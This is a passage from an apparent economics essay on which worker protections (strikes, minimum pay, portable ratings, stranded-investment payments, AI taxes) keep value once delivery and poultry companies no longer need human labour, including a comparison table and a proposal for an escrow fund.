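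A strike puts little pressure on a delivery company that can send robots instead. Portable ratings and access to several platforms would also lose their value, since rivals that don't need couriers won't compete for one with excellent reviews. Human review would still correct a false accusation of fraud, but a company that doesn't need the courier can restore the account and send it no jobs.

Minimum pay might even speed up the change. If a robot costs 14 an hour and the minimum is 15, the company will buy the robot, although the courier might have accepted 13. Abolishing the minimum would save the job only until the robot cost less than 13.

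Other protections depend on what people own or are owed. For example, a contract could require the integrator to pay off a grower's remaining loan if it stopped sending birds. If a grower had borrowed $900,000, to be repaid in equal yearly amounts over 15 years, and the company left after nine, it would owe $360,000. It would have to pay even if it no longer needed the farm.

| Protection | While the intermediary needs people | Once it doesn't |
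|---|---|---|
| Portable ratings, several platforms | Make it cheaper to leave for a better offer | Little use if rivals don't need people either |
| Associations and strikes | Raise pay by threatening to withhold work | No work left to withhold |
| Independent tests, human review | Correct unfair rejections and deactivations | Settle old claims, but can't bring new work |
| Minimum pay | Sets a floor for everyone with work | Helps only those who still have work |
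| Payment for stranded investments | Makes the company think twice before leaving | Company still owes the money |
| Limits on taking a home or land for business debts | Make it safer to refuse bad terms | Family keeps the home or land |
| Taxes on AI that fund payments to everyone | Make it easier to turn down bad work | Payments continue if the state can still collect the tax |

The last three still need somebody to enforce them, and a promise of $360,000 is worth little if the company is bankrupt or can defy the court. Collecting the money early would reduce this risk. In Adjei's laboratory game, sellers were more loyal when buyers had to set aside part of the payment in advance. An integrator could pay into an independent fund while the grower still had a loan, and the fund would pay the bank if the integrator stopped delivering birds. Few integrators would volunteer for this, so it would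 probably require a law or a shortage of farmers willing to build poultry houses.
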